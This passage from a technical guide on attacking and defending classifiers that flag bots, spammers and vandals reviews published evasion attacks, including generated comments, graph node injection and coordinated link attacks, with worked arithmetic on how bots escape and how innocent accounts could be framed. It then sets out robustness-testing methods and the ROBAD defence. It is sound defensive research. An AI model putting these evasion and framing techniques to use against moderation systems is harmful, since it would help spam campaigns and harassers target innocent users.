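Le and colleagues filtered out comments that were off-topic or contained more than one suspicious word. Malcom was still the most successful attack after filtering, and the spelling check alone removed about a third of the real comments. A classifier trained specifically to recognise Malcom's comments was right only 68% of the time. People shown a single comment correctly judged whether a machine had written it in 28 of 46 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing.

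The main lesson for accounts is that a stranger can write part of the classifier's input. The success rates don't carry over, because an article has one set of comments, while an account may have replies under hundreds of posts. If a classifier weighted all replies equally, an attacker targeting an account with 20 posts and ten replies to each would need 80 hostile replies to reach the same ratio of four to ten. For a new account with two replies, one would be enough. HRNN, the reduced TIES and Orenstein and Birman's language-model detectors don't use replies as input, so this attack can't affect them.

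### How a graph model passes information

In a stress test on TwiBot-22, *CSC* (2026) replaced the text of selected bots with matching text written by humans and left their connections alone. The part of the detector that read text was highly sensitive to the change, while the part that read the graph of connections remained stable. An operator facing such a detector would therefore do better to change the connections.

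A graph neural network updates each account's vector in rounds, called layers. In a simple version,

new vector = A × own vector + B × average of the neighbours' vectors

where A and B are learned weights. Many bot detectors learn one B for the accounts a user follows and another for the user's followers. After two rounds, an account's vector also contains information from its neighbours' neighbours.

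Here is an invented example with one number per account instead of a vector. A and B are both 0.5, and the model flags accounts at 0.5 or above. A bot has a value of 0.6 and three neighbours with values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5:

- With the three neighbours, their average is 0.6 and the bot's new value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The model flags it.
- With one added neighbour that has a value of 0, the average is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 and the new value is 0.525. The model still flags it.
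- With two such neighbours, the average is 1.8 / 5 = 0.36 and the new value is 0.48. The bot escapes.

If the bot had 300 neighbours with the same average, it would need 151 new ones, so accounts with few connections are much easier to attack. The attacker may also need fewer new accounts than in this example, because the entries of a real vector can be negative. A single new neighbour with a value of −0.3 would bring the original bot down to 0.4875.

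### One new account next to a bot

*JANUS* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change existing links or accounts from node injection, which adds new accounts. Feng and colleagues' bots, which followed and unfollowed others, are an example of the first kind. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) applied node injection to bot detection in *My Brother Helps Me*. Their attacker creates one account and links it to the target bot or one of the bot's neighbours, to make the detector classify both the new account and the target bot as human.

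The attacker doesn't know the detector's parameters, so Wang and colleagues trained a graph network as a surrogate. A second network uses the bot's vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the surrogate's weights to generate a vector for the new account and select its link. Another step converts the new account's vector into profile values that a person could set up. The new account has no followers and no text, and is at most 100 days old.

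Wang and colleagues attacked four graph networks on Cresci-2015, which has 5,301 accounts, and on five samples of about 50,000 accounts from TwiBot-22. The table gives the share of target bots that each detector classified as human after the attack. The last two columns show simpler versions of the attack, in which the new account either copied the bot's features or linked to a random account near the bot.

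| Detector | Cresci-2015 | TwiBot-22 | TwiBot-22, copied features | TwiBot-22, random link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.8% |
| HGT | 94.8% | 89.4% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| R-GCN | 95.7% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

These figures don't show how much effect the new account had, because the paper doesn't report how many bots each detector missed before the attack. Only about 9% of the accounts in the TwiBot-22 samples were bots, and a detector trained on such data may miss many bots. If a detector had missed 60% of the bots before the attack and 74% after it, the attack would have reversed only 35% of the detector's correct verdicts on bots.

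Results from simpler versions of the attack make this a serious possibility. A copy of a bot should make the account it is linked to look more like a bot, yet adding one worked almost as well as the full method against two of the four detectors. Either almost any new link disturbs these two detectors, or they already missed most of the bots before the attack. Careful design did help the new accounts themselves avoid detection. The TwiBot-22 detectors flagged 3% to 13% of the designed accounts, compared with 27% to 39% of the copies.

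The new accounts may also be hard to create in practice. Their profiles can list up to 5,000 followed accounts, but the attack adds only one link to the graph. This is possible only if the other followed accounts are outside the part of the network that the detector reads. On Cresci-2015, following 5,000 accounts is about eight standard deviations above the average, so one such neighbour could have an unusually large influence.

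Newer work on graph models in general removes some of these limits. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses language models to write the text of the injected nodes, so an attacker wouldn't have to leave the new account empty. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) injects a single node and uses a limited number of queries to the target model to improve the attack. Neither result shows how well the method would work on a social platform, where an attacker can lose an account after a failed attempt.

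### Many accounts under one attacker

*RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker 200 accounts. The attacker can read public posts, profiles and links, and knows some accounts' labels, but can change only the links between their own accounts and others.

Of the 200 accounts, 100 were simple automated bots and 50 were "cyborgs" with fuller profiles and more connections. A diffusion model created each of the other 50 by adding noise to a real user's features and then removing it, which left a slightly altered copy. Three learning programs, one for each type of account, chose which account to link to each target. Their reward was 1 when the surrogate misclassified the target and −1 when it didn't. The table shows the accuracy of three of the six detectors before and after the attack.

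| Detector | TwiBot-20 | Cresci-2015 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.1%, 71.9% | 91.8%, 63.2% | 78.5%, 76.1% |
| GAT | 85.5%, 54.1% | 92.0%, 48.2% | 73.0%, 72.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 85.4%, 84.0% | 95.1%, 56.6% | 85.7%, 83.4% |

The differences between datasets fit the averaging example. About 2,100 new links ruined the detectors on Cresci-2015, which has fewer than three links per account, while roughly 6,000 had little effect on MGTAB, which has about 167 per account. On TwiBot-20, adding links at random lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the choice of links mattered.

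GraphSAGE reads only a sample of each account's neighbours. Yang and colleagues suggest that this protected it on TwiBot-20, because the sample often left out the added links. Sampling gave little protection on Cresci-2015, so an operator can't rely on it alone.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main results, the attack lowered the six detectors' accuracy by 29 to 49 percentage points on Cresci-2015 and by 0.2 to 6.6 points on MGTAB. In a later experiment in the same paper, the drops were 10 to 18 points on Cresci-2015 and 3 to 32 points on what appears to be MGTAB. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They recommend looking for coordinated groups instead of judging each account separately, but they tested no defence.

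### A spammer and a detector that adapt to each other

Someone who runs many accounts can also choose which one posts next. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a game between a spammer who promotes businesses on Yelp and an operator who combines several detectors.

The spammer's payoff is the estimated increase in the businesses' revenue. Dou and colleagues took the estimate from earlier research on Yelp. For a business v,

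- revenue = 1 + 0.035 × (average rating of v − average rating of all businesses) + 0.036 × (average rating of v by elite reviewers)
- payoff = revenue after the attack and the operator's filtering − revenue before

Elite reviewers are users whom Yelp recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews. If fake reviews raise a restaurant's average rating from 3.5 to 4 and its average among elite reviewers from 3.5 to 4.5, the payoff is 0.035 × 0.5 + 0.036 × 1 = 0.0535, or about 5% of the baseline revenue of 1. The datasets didn't record elite status, so Dou and colleagues treated accounts with more than ten reviews as elite.

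The spammer has five strategies. Four use elite accounts, and three of these pick whichever account currently looks least suspicious by a particular measure. The fifth opens new accounts that post one review each. The operator has five detectors, including Fraudar, which looks for dense groups of accounts that review the same businesses. Each round has three steps:

1. For each business, the spammer picks a strategy at random, with probabilities p, and posts fake reviews.
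2. The operator combines the detectors' scores, with weights q, and removes the most suspicious 1% of reviews.
3. The spammer raises the probabilities of the strategies that earned most. The operator changes the weights so that the most profitable missed reviews would get higher scores.

In symbols, the two sides are solving

min over q, max over p, of the sum of max(0, payoff(v)) over all target businesses

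The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dou and colleagues call the resulting detector Nash-Detect.

For four of the five detectors, raising recall from 0 to 80% reduced the spammer's payoff only slightly, because they caught many reviews by new accounts, which earned little, and missed the reviews by elite accounts. On the Chicago data, the new-account strategy earned between 0.53 and 0.59 against any single detector, while the elite strategies earned about 4.9 against every detector except Fraudar. Fraudar substantially reduced the payoff for only two of the four elite strategies, to 1.4 and 3.1.

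Dou and colleagues trained Nash-Detect for 50 rounds, then tested it against new sets of spam accounts promoting the same businesses. On the Chicago and New York data, it left the spammer a lower average payoff than any single detector or an equal mix of all five. On YelpZip, the largest dataset, Fraudar alone did better. They attribute this to more of the test accounts having over 100 reviews, which created dense groups that Fraudar could easily find.

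In this game, Nash-Detect adapts only by changing the weights of its five fixed detectors, so it can't learn to recognise a pattern that all five miss. The final test also used the five spamming strategies equally often, so it doesn't show how much a spammer could earn by studying the finished detector. The spammer also didn't write convincing text.

Nash-Detect scores reviews, although some of its detectors first score accounts and then apply those scores to the accounts' reviews. To use the method on whole accounts, an operator would have to define the harm that a missed account causes. That may be worth the effort, since a classifier that finds 80% of malicious accounts can still miss most of the harm if the other 20% are the influential ones.

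### Making an innocent account look malicious

A rival or harasser might want a classifier to flag someone else's benign account as malicious. PETGEN can cause this kind of false positive, but only by adding a post from that account. A third party would need to use replies, links or other material that the victim doesn't control.

Businesses do attack their competitors' reputations. Dou and colleagues note that businesses selling similar products are the most likely to attack one another's ratings, and cite a 2013 news report that Samsung had to pay $340,000 for faking online comments. Such comments are meant to influence customers, though, and the case doesn't show that anyone tricked a classifier into flagging an innocent account.

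Some experiments come closer to this kind of attack, though they targeted articles and businesses rather than accounts. Comments generated by Malcom made a white-box detector label real news as fake about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. In one example, a short, ordinary-looking comment changed the verdict on a genuine article from *The Guardian*. Dou and colleagues tested one-star reviews meant to lower a business's revenue. Their defense, Nash-Detect, kept the damage below the worst case for a single detector.

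RoBCtrl may have caused detectors to label some humans as bots, since it rewards any wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the number of these errors is unknown.

The idea that a stranger could frame an account by following it is therefore still a conjecture, but the averaging example shows how it could work. Suppose an innocent user has a value of 0.3 and three neighbours who average 0.3. Four bot followers, each with a value of 1, would raise the neighbours' average to 4.9 / 7 = 0.7 and the user's new value to 0.5, which is enough for a flag. An attacker would need 400 bots to do the same to a user with 300 such neighbours. New users and people with few connections would be the easiest to frame.

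The attack works only if the model gives weight to incoming links. On most platforms, anyone can follow a public account without its owner's consent, but only the owner decides whom it follows. A tester can check the risk by adding bot followers to known innocent accounts in a copy of the graph and counting the new false positives. If there are many, the operator shouldn't restrict accounts based on their followers alone, since the graph doesn't show whether the owner or an enemy paid for them.

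## How to test a classifier and read the results

A test of an account-level classifier compares its verdicts on the same accounts before and after their histories are changed. The tester should set the attacker's limits and the measures of success before running the test, because choosing them after seeing the results can make almost any classifier look safe.

### Decide what the attacker may do

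The test plan should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web, gives an example. Its stronger attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights. The attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds but can't reuse what they learn on one page against another.

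For an account-level classifier, the attacker might be a paid reviewer who must keep ten old reviews online. They can add up to five posts in two weeks, know that the classifier averages the latest 20 posts, and have three accounts they can lose while experimenting.

The permitted changes must affect the classifier's inputs, and each part of the input that an attacker can change needs its own attack. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained one random forest on metadata from 2,432 Twitter accounts, such as account age and follower count, and another on features of each account's description and one tweet. Rewriting the bots' tweets to contain fewer links, hashtags and other signs of spam lowered the text model's area under the ROC curve (the chance that it scores a random bot above a random human) from 0.842 to 0.785. The metadata model stayed at 0.981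 because none of its inputs had changed. Katyal did not simulate buying an old account with followers, which would change several of those inputs at once.

Testing several strengths of attack also helps, because it shows how quickly a classifier gets worse. Katyal tested a text model by rewriting none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the bots' tweets. In a harsher test that replaced the text features with values typical of humans, the area under the curve fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. Katyal expects the effect of a real language model to lie between the two results, but the study didn't use one.

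### Split the data by account and by time

All versions of an account, attacked or not, should be on the same side of the train/test split. If the training data contains an account's history and the test data contains the same history with one extra post, the classifier may simply recognise the account. Accounts run by the same person or campaign should also stay together.

The attacker's surrogate needs to be trained on different accounts from the target, because sharing training data makes a black-box attack look easier than it is. The tester also needs a separate set of accounts for choosing thresholds and other settings, so that the final test accounts don't influence those choices.

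A split by time trains the classifier on histories up to a certain date and tests it on accounts that appeared later. He and colleagues didn't split by time for PETGEN or ROBAD, so their results don't show how well the classifiers would work on newer accounts. Accuracy can drop sharply, as Botometer's did on TwiBot-20. Each test history should also stop when the platform would have had to decide. On Wikipedia, a vandal's record usually ends soon after an administrator's block, so its length alone may reveal the label.

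### Measure the unattacked classifier

The unattacked classifier needs a comparison with the simplest possible rule, which is to call every account malicious. If a share π of the accounts is malicious, this rule has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

On the Wikipedia data, π is 397/794 = 0.5 and F1 is 1/1.5 = 0.667. On Yelp, π is 1,924/3,940 = 0.488 and F1 is 0.977/1.488 = 0.656. Three of the four unattacked classifiers in the PETGEN study score lower than this:

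| Classifier and dataset | F1 without attack | F1 for calling everyone malicious |
|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| TIES, Wikipedia | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| HRNN, Yelp | 0.636 | 0.656 |
| TIES, Yelp | 0.686 | 0.656 |

The comparison assumes that F1 describes the malicious class, but He and colleagues never say so. If it describes the benign class, the equivalent baseline calls everyone benign. The Yelp baseline then rises to 0.677, and the same three classifiers score below it. If F1 is instead averaged over the two classes, the baseline is only about 0.33 and all four classifiers beat it easily.

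The later study, by He and colleagues, reports a precision of 0.615 and a recall of 0.820 for ROBAD on the Wikipedia data. These figures must describe a single class, because precision averaged over the classes can't be lower than recall averaged over them when the classes are equal in size and the classifier is better than chance. The 2021 study probably used the same measure, so its figures are unlikely to be averages.

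A classifier can still be useful if its F1 score is lower than the baseline of flagging everyone. Suppose it correctly flags 240 of 400 vandals and wrongly flags 138 of 400 honest editors. Its F1 score is 0.617, the same as TIES's, but it classifies 63% of the accounts correctly, compared with 50% for flagging everyone.

An attack can damage a classifier and still raise its F1 score. This classifier's F1 would rise to 0.667, for example, if an attack made it flag every editor. Something similar may have happened in the black-box tests of TIES on Wikipedia, where HotFlip and TextBugger reversed 13.8% and 14.0% of the correct verdicts, yet F1 rose from 0.617 to 0.642 and 0.627 respectively. A tester should therefore report the four underlying counts: malicious accounts caught and missed, and honest accounts cleared and wrongly flagged.

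### Run the controls

Adding a post lengthens the history and may introduce a new subject. If the classifier reads a fixed number of posts, the new post can also push out the oldest one. Controls measure these side effects, which occur even if the post contains nothing designed to mislead the classifier.

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The account's real next post | How often verdicts change in normal use |
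| A random post by another user | The effect of any new text |
| A copy of an old post | The effect of one more post in the user's own words |
| A generated post without attack training | The effect of machine-written text |
| Removing the oldest post and adding nothing | The effect of losing old evidence |

The generated control should match the attack in everything except the attack training. On Yelp, full PETGEN's attack rate against HRNN (the share of correct verdicts it reversed) was almost ten percentage points above the basic generator's. But He and colleagues also tested the basic generator with the weighting that favours past posts from similar contexts, still without attack training. Its attack rate was then 19.2%, only two points below full PETGEN's. Both differences are approximate, because the versions without attack training may have been tested against a different classifier.

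Every control should use the same accounts as the attack. The tester can then count how many accounts escape only with the attack post, only with the control post, and in both tests.

### Run the optimised attacks

A white-box attack estimates the worst case, and a black-box attack shows what an outsider might achieve. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. If it doesn't, the tester has probably not optimised it properly, or chance has affected the results. PETGEN's white-box attack had a lower attack rate than the black-box attack in two of the four comparisons, so its results don't set an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

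The problem may lie in the attack's loss, the quantity it tries to minimise. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that many evaluations used a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack succeeded. PETGEN's loss for a malicious account, −log(1 − F), has this weakness. Lowering the classifier's malicious probability from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the loss by 2.3, but the account remains flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the verdict but reduces the loss by only 0.2. Training may therefore concentrate on accounts that the attack has little chance of clearing. A better loss for the attacker would stop falling once an account is safely below the threshold and wouldn't give extra weight to the most confident verdicts.

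Tramèr and colleagues also recommend starting with simple attacks, because their failures are easier to understand, and trying more than one optimisation method. Methods that use only the classifier's scores or verdicts sometimes succeed where gradients are unhelpful. This matters for text because a gradient gives a small change to a word's vector, and the changed vector may not match any real word. For an account-level classifier, a simple score-based attack is to have a language model write 50 plausible posts for each account and keep the one with the lowest malicious score.

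*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests testing a classifier against the best available attack for each input. If one attack gets accounts 1 to 30 past the classifier and another gets accounts 21 to 50 past it, each succeeds on 30 accounts, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 50.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that if the attacks in a test are flawed, any certificate of robustness based on them may be invalid.

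### Let the attacker adapt to the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can build a new attack against the changed version.

Older attacks are still useful for measuring a baseline, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes, but they tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives figures from a different problem, in which the attacker tries to work out what data a model was trained on. One defence reduced the attacker's score to 0.548, where guessing scores 0.5, but an attacker who knew about the defence and measured something else scored 0.694.

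An adaptive test can be too weak to show that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences against altered inputs, almost all of which had already had some form of adaptive testing, and broke every one at least partly. Often the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. No single attack worked on all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern with 12 defences for language models and argues that tests should include human attackers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of this research, argues that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than the problems studied earlier.

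Suppose a platform protects its classifier with a filter that ignores posts unlike the user's earlier ones. An attack designed for the classifier alone may fail because the filter ignores its posts. In an adaptive test, the attacker looks for a post that passes the filter and still lowers the account's score. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system, including any processing before the model, and then checking whether one weak component is enough to defeat the system.

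A classifier that withstands an adaptive attack may still be vulnerable to a better one that the tester missed. The report should describe the failed attempts and the time spent on them, so that readers can judge how hard the tester tried.

### Count evasion and false accusation separately

PETGEN is designed to flip verdicts in both directions, so a drop in F1 or a high attack rate reflects both malicious accounts that evade detection, which is all a spammer wants, and benign accounts that are wrongly flagged.

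This mixture could explain PETGEN's odd result against TIES on Wikipedia. The black-box attack reversed more of the correct verdicts than the white-box attack (33.0% versus 24.0%) but left a higher F1 (0.578 versus 0.478).

The invented classifier with an F1 score of 0.617 shows what may have happened. It was right about 502 of 800 accounts, so an attack rate of 33% means 166 reversals. F1 falls least if all of these are honest editors. The classifier then wrongly flags 138 + 166 = 304 honest editors, still finds 240 vandals and misses 160, and

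F1 = 2 × 240 / (2 × 240 + 304 + 160) = 0.508

The reported score was higher, at 0.578. Other mixes of errors that give a starting F1 of 0.617 don't explain the difference, because F1 after the attack would still be below about 0.56. Either the added posts also corrected some wrong verdicts, or the scores before and after the attack came from different runs.

In the invented case, F1 would reach 0.578 if the posts also led the classifier to catch 46 of the 160 vandals it had missed. The attack with the highest attack rate on this dataset would then have helped no vandals. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't include the counts that would confirm or rule this out.

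A tester can avoid the problem by running two tests, changing only malicious accounts in one to count how many escape detection, and only honest accounts in the other to count how many the classifier newly flags. If the classifier is a language model, the tester also needs to count refusals and unusable answers separately, because their effect depends on what the platform does with an account that gets no verdict.

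Accuracy also doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly missed bots or wrongly flagged humans. In Orenstein and Birman's tests on equal numbers of bots and humans, Llama and Gemma had almost the same accuracy, about 90%. An estimate cited by He and colleagues put fake accounts at 5% of Facebook's monthly active users in 2019. If 5% of 10,000 accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, Llama would catch 497 of the 500 bots and wrongly flag about 1,680 humans, for an accuracy of 83%. Gemma would catch 433 bots and wrongly flag 760 humans, for an accuracy of 92%.

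Defences also need to be tested for false positives. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most published evaluations in that field omit them, although a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40% of legitimate behaviour.

The false positive rate also depends on which innocent accounts are in the test. On Katyal's 730 test accounts, the metadata model wrongly flagged 14 of 416 humans (3.4%) and missed 37 of 314 bots (11.8%). But 46% of the humans in the full dataset were verified, and judging from the reported averages, the humans typically had nearly 10,000 followers, compared with about 175 for the bots. An ordinary person who joined last month is more like those bots than those humans, so the test set should include many new and little-known honest users, and their false positive rate should be reported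 separately.

### Allow for chance, doubtful labels and longer attacks

If an attack reverses a share a of n correct verdicts, a rough 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

On the Wikipedia data, PETGEN's white-box attack rate against HRNN was 27.0%. With n at about 500 accounts, the margin of error is almost four percentage points in each direction. Malcom's rate was 25.5%. The difference is seven or eight accounts, too few to show that PETGEN is better.

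This formula covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test accounts. Retraining the classifier or generating new posts adds more, which may be why copied posts gave TIES such different F1 scores in the two Wikipedia tests. He et al. report only averages, but Katyal also reports how much results varied between the five folds. The text model's F1 averaged 0.702, with a standard deviation of 0.029, on a dataset three times the size of the Wikipedia one. A tester should repeat the whole process at least five times, including training and post generation, and report the range.

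More data or more runs won't correct bad labels, and on Yelp the attack can make correct labels wrong. If one filtered review is enough to label a reviewer a spammer, a benign account should be relabeled when the attack adds a review that the filter would catch. He and colleagues keep the old label. Some of the benign accounts that the attack made look malicious may therefore be ones that Yelp's own filter would also have flagged. Two people who don't know the classifier's predictions should check a sample of the accounts whose classification the attack reversed, including their new posts.

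Both studies by He and colleagues add only one post, so an operator can learn little from them about an attacker who adds many posts over time. Testing with one, two, five, ten and 20 added posts shows whether a classifier that withstands the first post fails soon afterwards. If the classifier reads only the latest 20 posts, the last test replaces everything it reads. The real-next-post control should add the same number of genuine posts in each test, because 20 genuine new posts will also change some verdicts.

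### A worked report for 1,000 accounts

All the numbers in this example are invented. The classifier reads text, and a filter removes posts that are unlike the account's earlier ones. The set-up is as follows:

- The test set has 200 malicious and 800 honest accounts, all newer than the training data. Human reviewers assigned the labels.
- The attacker can add posts but can't edit or delete old ones.
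- The black-box attacker has the classifier's verdicts on 500 other accounts. The white-box attacker has its parameters. Only the adaptive attacker knows about the filter.
- The tester trained the classifier and generated the posts five times. The tables show one typical run.

Without an attack, the classifier catches 150 of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 40 of the honest ones.

| Change to the malicious accounts | Caught accounts that escape (of 150) | Missed accounts newly caught (of 50) | Missed in total (of 200) |
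|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Real next post | 9 | 4 | 55 |
| Random post by another user | 12 | 5 | 57 |
| Copied old post | 9 | 3 | 56 |
| Generated post, not optimised | 15 | 4 | 61 |
| Optimised post, black-box | 27 | 2 | 75 |
| Optimised post, white-box | 36 | 1 | 85 |
| Optimised post, white-box and adaptive | 54 | 1 | 103 |
| Five adaptive posts | 81 | 0 | 131 |

With one adaptive post, 36% of the accounts that the classifier had caught escape detection, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With the generated control, 10% escape. If 11 accounts escape under both conditions, 43 escape only with the adaptive post and four only with the control. Those 47 accounts should split roughly evenly if the two kinds of post are equally effective, so such an uneven split clearly shows that the optimisation works. A tester who had stopped at the ordinary white-box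 attack would have reported 24% instead of 36%.

| Change to the honest accounts | Newly flagged (of 760) | Newly cleared (of 40) | Wrongly flagged in total (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Real next post | 8 | 6 | 42 |
| Post optimised to incriminate, white-box | 76 | 1 | 115 |

Only the owner or someone who has hijacked the account can add the incriminating post, so the operator may care more about the 42 false positives after normal posting.

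PETGEN's attack rate would count together the 36 malicious accounts that escape under the ordinary white-box attack and the 76 honest accounts newly flagged as malicious. The rate would be 12.3% (112 of 910 correct classifications), about half the rate at which malicious accounts escape. F1 would fall from 0.769 to 0.535, but only to 0.648 if the attacker left the honest accounts alone.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading. When each malicious account has one adaptive post and the honest accounts are unchanged, accuracy falls only from 91% to 85.7%, while the share of malicious accounts that the classifier misses rises from 25% to almost 52%.

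## How to train and design a classifier that resists these attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training. The training data includes a vandal's history twice, once unchanged and once with a harmless new post at the end, and both copies are labelled "malicious". Fursov and colleagues used adversarial training to make models of bank records robust to most of their attacks. ROBAD, the classifier that He and colleagues published in 2025, combines adversarial training on posts with a different architecture and a second training task.

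### How ROBAD works

ROBAD is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each item as a weighted mix of other items and learns the weights. An encoder reads each post in both directions, so each word's vector depends on the words before and after it. A decoder then combines the post vectors into a vector for the account. It processes the posts in time order, and at each post it can use only that post and earlier ones.

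During training, ROBAD processes two versions of every history:

- e = the account vector for the original history, [P]
- e′ = the account vector for the history with an added post, [P, p]

The classification loss for one account adds the errors on the two versions:

L_class = −log(probability of the correct label given e) − log(probability of the correct label given e′)

Suppose the model gives a vandal a 0.8 probability of being malicious before the added post and 0.3 after it. The loss is 0.22 on the original history and 1.20 on the attacked copy, so most of the correction comes from the attacked copy.

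The second task uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving the two versions of one history similar vectors and giving different accounts dissimilar ones. A small network first converts e and e′ into new vectors, z and z′. The loss is

L_contrast = −log [ exp(sim(z, z′)) / Σ exp(sim(z, zᵢ)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The sum covers the other accounts in the training batch, in both their original and attacked versions. ROBAD trains on 32 accounts at a time, so each history has one partner and 62 vectors to move away from. If the similarity between z and z′ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the loss falls by 0.6.

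The total loss is a weighted average:

L = 0.1 × L_contrast + 0.9 × L_class

Raising the weight on the contrastive loss from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered ROBAD's F1 score without an attack from 0.701 to 0.670 on Wikipedia and from 0.708 to 0.661 on Yelp. A weight of 0.9 lowered it to below 0.6 on both. One likely reason is that the contrastive loss separates every account from every other, including accounts with the same label. About half of the 62 vectors in the contrastive loss's sum for a vandal belong to other vandals, which the classification loss trains the model to group together.

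### What the results show

Bing He and colleagues compared ROBAD with HRNN, the reduced TIES and three other models. The first, F-BERT, uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each post into a vector, and another transformer layer to process the sequence of vectors. The second, the fine-tuning defence, trains a model on the original histories, saves a frozen copy, and then continues training on attacked histories with a penalty when the new predictions differ from the frozen copy's. The third, the mixup defence, trains on blends of original and attacked examples.

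The table gives F1 scores, with the relative drop after one added post in brackets.

| Classifier | Wikipedia, no attack | PETGEN | LLaMA | Yelp, no attack | PETGEN | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 0.658 | 0.605 (8.1%) | 0.628 (4.6%) | 0.675 | 0.641 (5.0%) | 0.628 (7.0%) |
| TIES | 0.666 | 0.591 (11.3%) | 0.581 (12.8%) | 0.683 | 0.661 (3.2%) | 0.659 (3.5%) |
| F-BERT | 0.582 | 0.573 (1.5%) | 0.570 (2.1%) | 0.601 | 0.587 (2.3%) | 0.571 (5.0%) |
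| Fine-tuning defence | 0.682 | 0.620 (9.1%) | 0.631 (7.5%) | 0.656 | 0.650 (0.9%) | 0.652 (0.6%) |
| Mixup defence | 0.671 | 0.641 (4.5%) | 0.665 (0.9%) | 0.688 | 0.673 (2.2%) | 0.664 (3.5%) |
| ROBAD | 0.701 | 0.695 (0.9%) | 0.697 (0.6%) | 0.708 | 0.700 (1.1%) | 0.682 (3.7%) |

ROBAD had the highest F1 score in every column. He and colleagues also claim that its score fell the least across the attack settings, but this is true only on Wikipedia. On Yelp, LLaMA's posts lowered ROBAD's score by 3.7%, slightly more than TIES's and much more than the fine-tuning defence's.

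The fine-tuning defence's F1 also fell slightly less than ROBAD's under PETGEN on Yelp. The paper reports the opposite because one of its tables lists the fine-tuning defence's F1 before the attack as 0.665, while two others list it as 0.656. The reported precision and recall imply about 0.651, so 0.656 is probably correct. The average drop of 0.713% that the paper reports for ROBAD is for Wikipedia only, and the average on Yelp is 2.4%.

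A high and stable F1 score on Wikipedia is also weaker evidence than it appears. A classifier that flagged every editor would score 0.667, and no added post could change its output. ROBAD's precision of 0.615 and recall of 0.820 imply that it caught about 326 of the 397 vandals but also flagged about 204 of the 397 honest editors. It classified 65% of the accounts correctly, compared with 68% for TIES. The Yelp result is more convincing. ROBAD classified 71% of the reviewers correctly, compared with 69% for TIES, although it still flagged 28% of the honest ones.

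### Which parts of ROBAD help

He and colleagues removed each half of the design in turn. In the table, "two-stage reading" means the encoder and decoder, and "attack training" means what they call the adversary-aware module. Each cell gives the F1 score without an attack, then after the PETGEN attack, then after the LLaMA attack.

| Version | Wikipedia | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Full ROBAD | 0.701, 0.695, 0.697 | 0.708, 0.700, 0.682 |
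| Without two-stage reading | 0.673, 0.661, 0.623 | 0.664, 0.652, 0.642 |
| Without attack training | 0.690, 0.652, 0.619 | 0.678, 0.647, 0.631 |

Two-stage reading contributed more than attack training to F1 when there was no attack, but attack training contributed more to robustness. Without attack training, the score fell by 5% to 10% under attack.

It is less clear which part of the attack training caused the improvement. The scores without attack training, 0.690 and 0.678, are identical to those for a contrastive weight of zero, so the two rows may describe the same model. But a model with zero weight on the contrastive loss would still train on attacked histories, because L_class includes them. If the ablation used that model, ordinary adversarial training left much of the weakness in place and the contrastive loss removed it. If the ablation used a model trained without any attacked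 histories, the experiment can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the contrastive loss. An operator should test adversarial training alone before adding the contrastive loss.

Small design changes also had large effects. Adding a second encoder layer lowered F1 on Yelp from 0.708 to 0.659, a drop more than twice the gap between ROBAD and the mixup defence. He et al. attribute this to overfitting on small datasets. They do not mention using separate accounts to choose the number of layers or the contrastive weight, so the headline scores may be somewhat optimistic.

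### Attacks that ROBAD has not faced

Nothing in the paper indicates that the attacker adapted to ROBAD. In an adaptive test, the attacker would train PETGEN against the finished model or use ROBAD's scores to choose among many generated posts. He and colleagues don't specify which generator wrote the attacked copies used for training. If it was PETGEN, the larger drop under LLaMA on Yelp could mean that the training only partly protects against a different generator, though the Wikipedia results don't follow that pattern.

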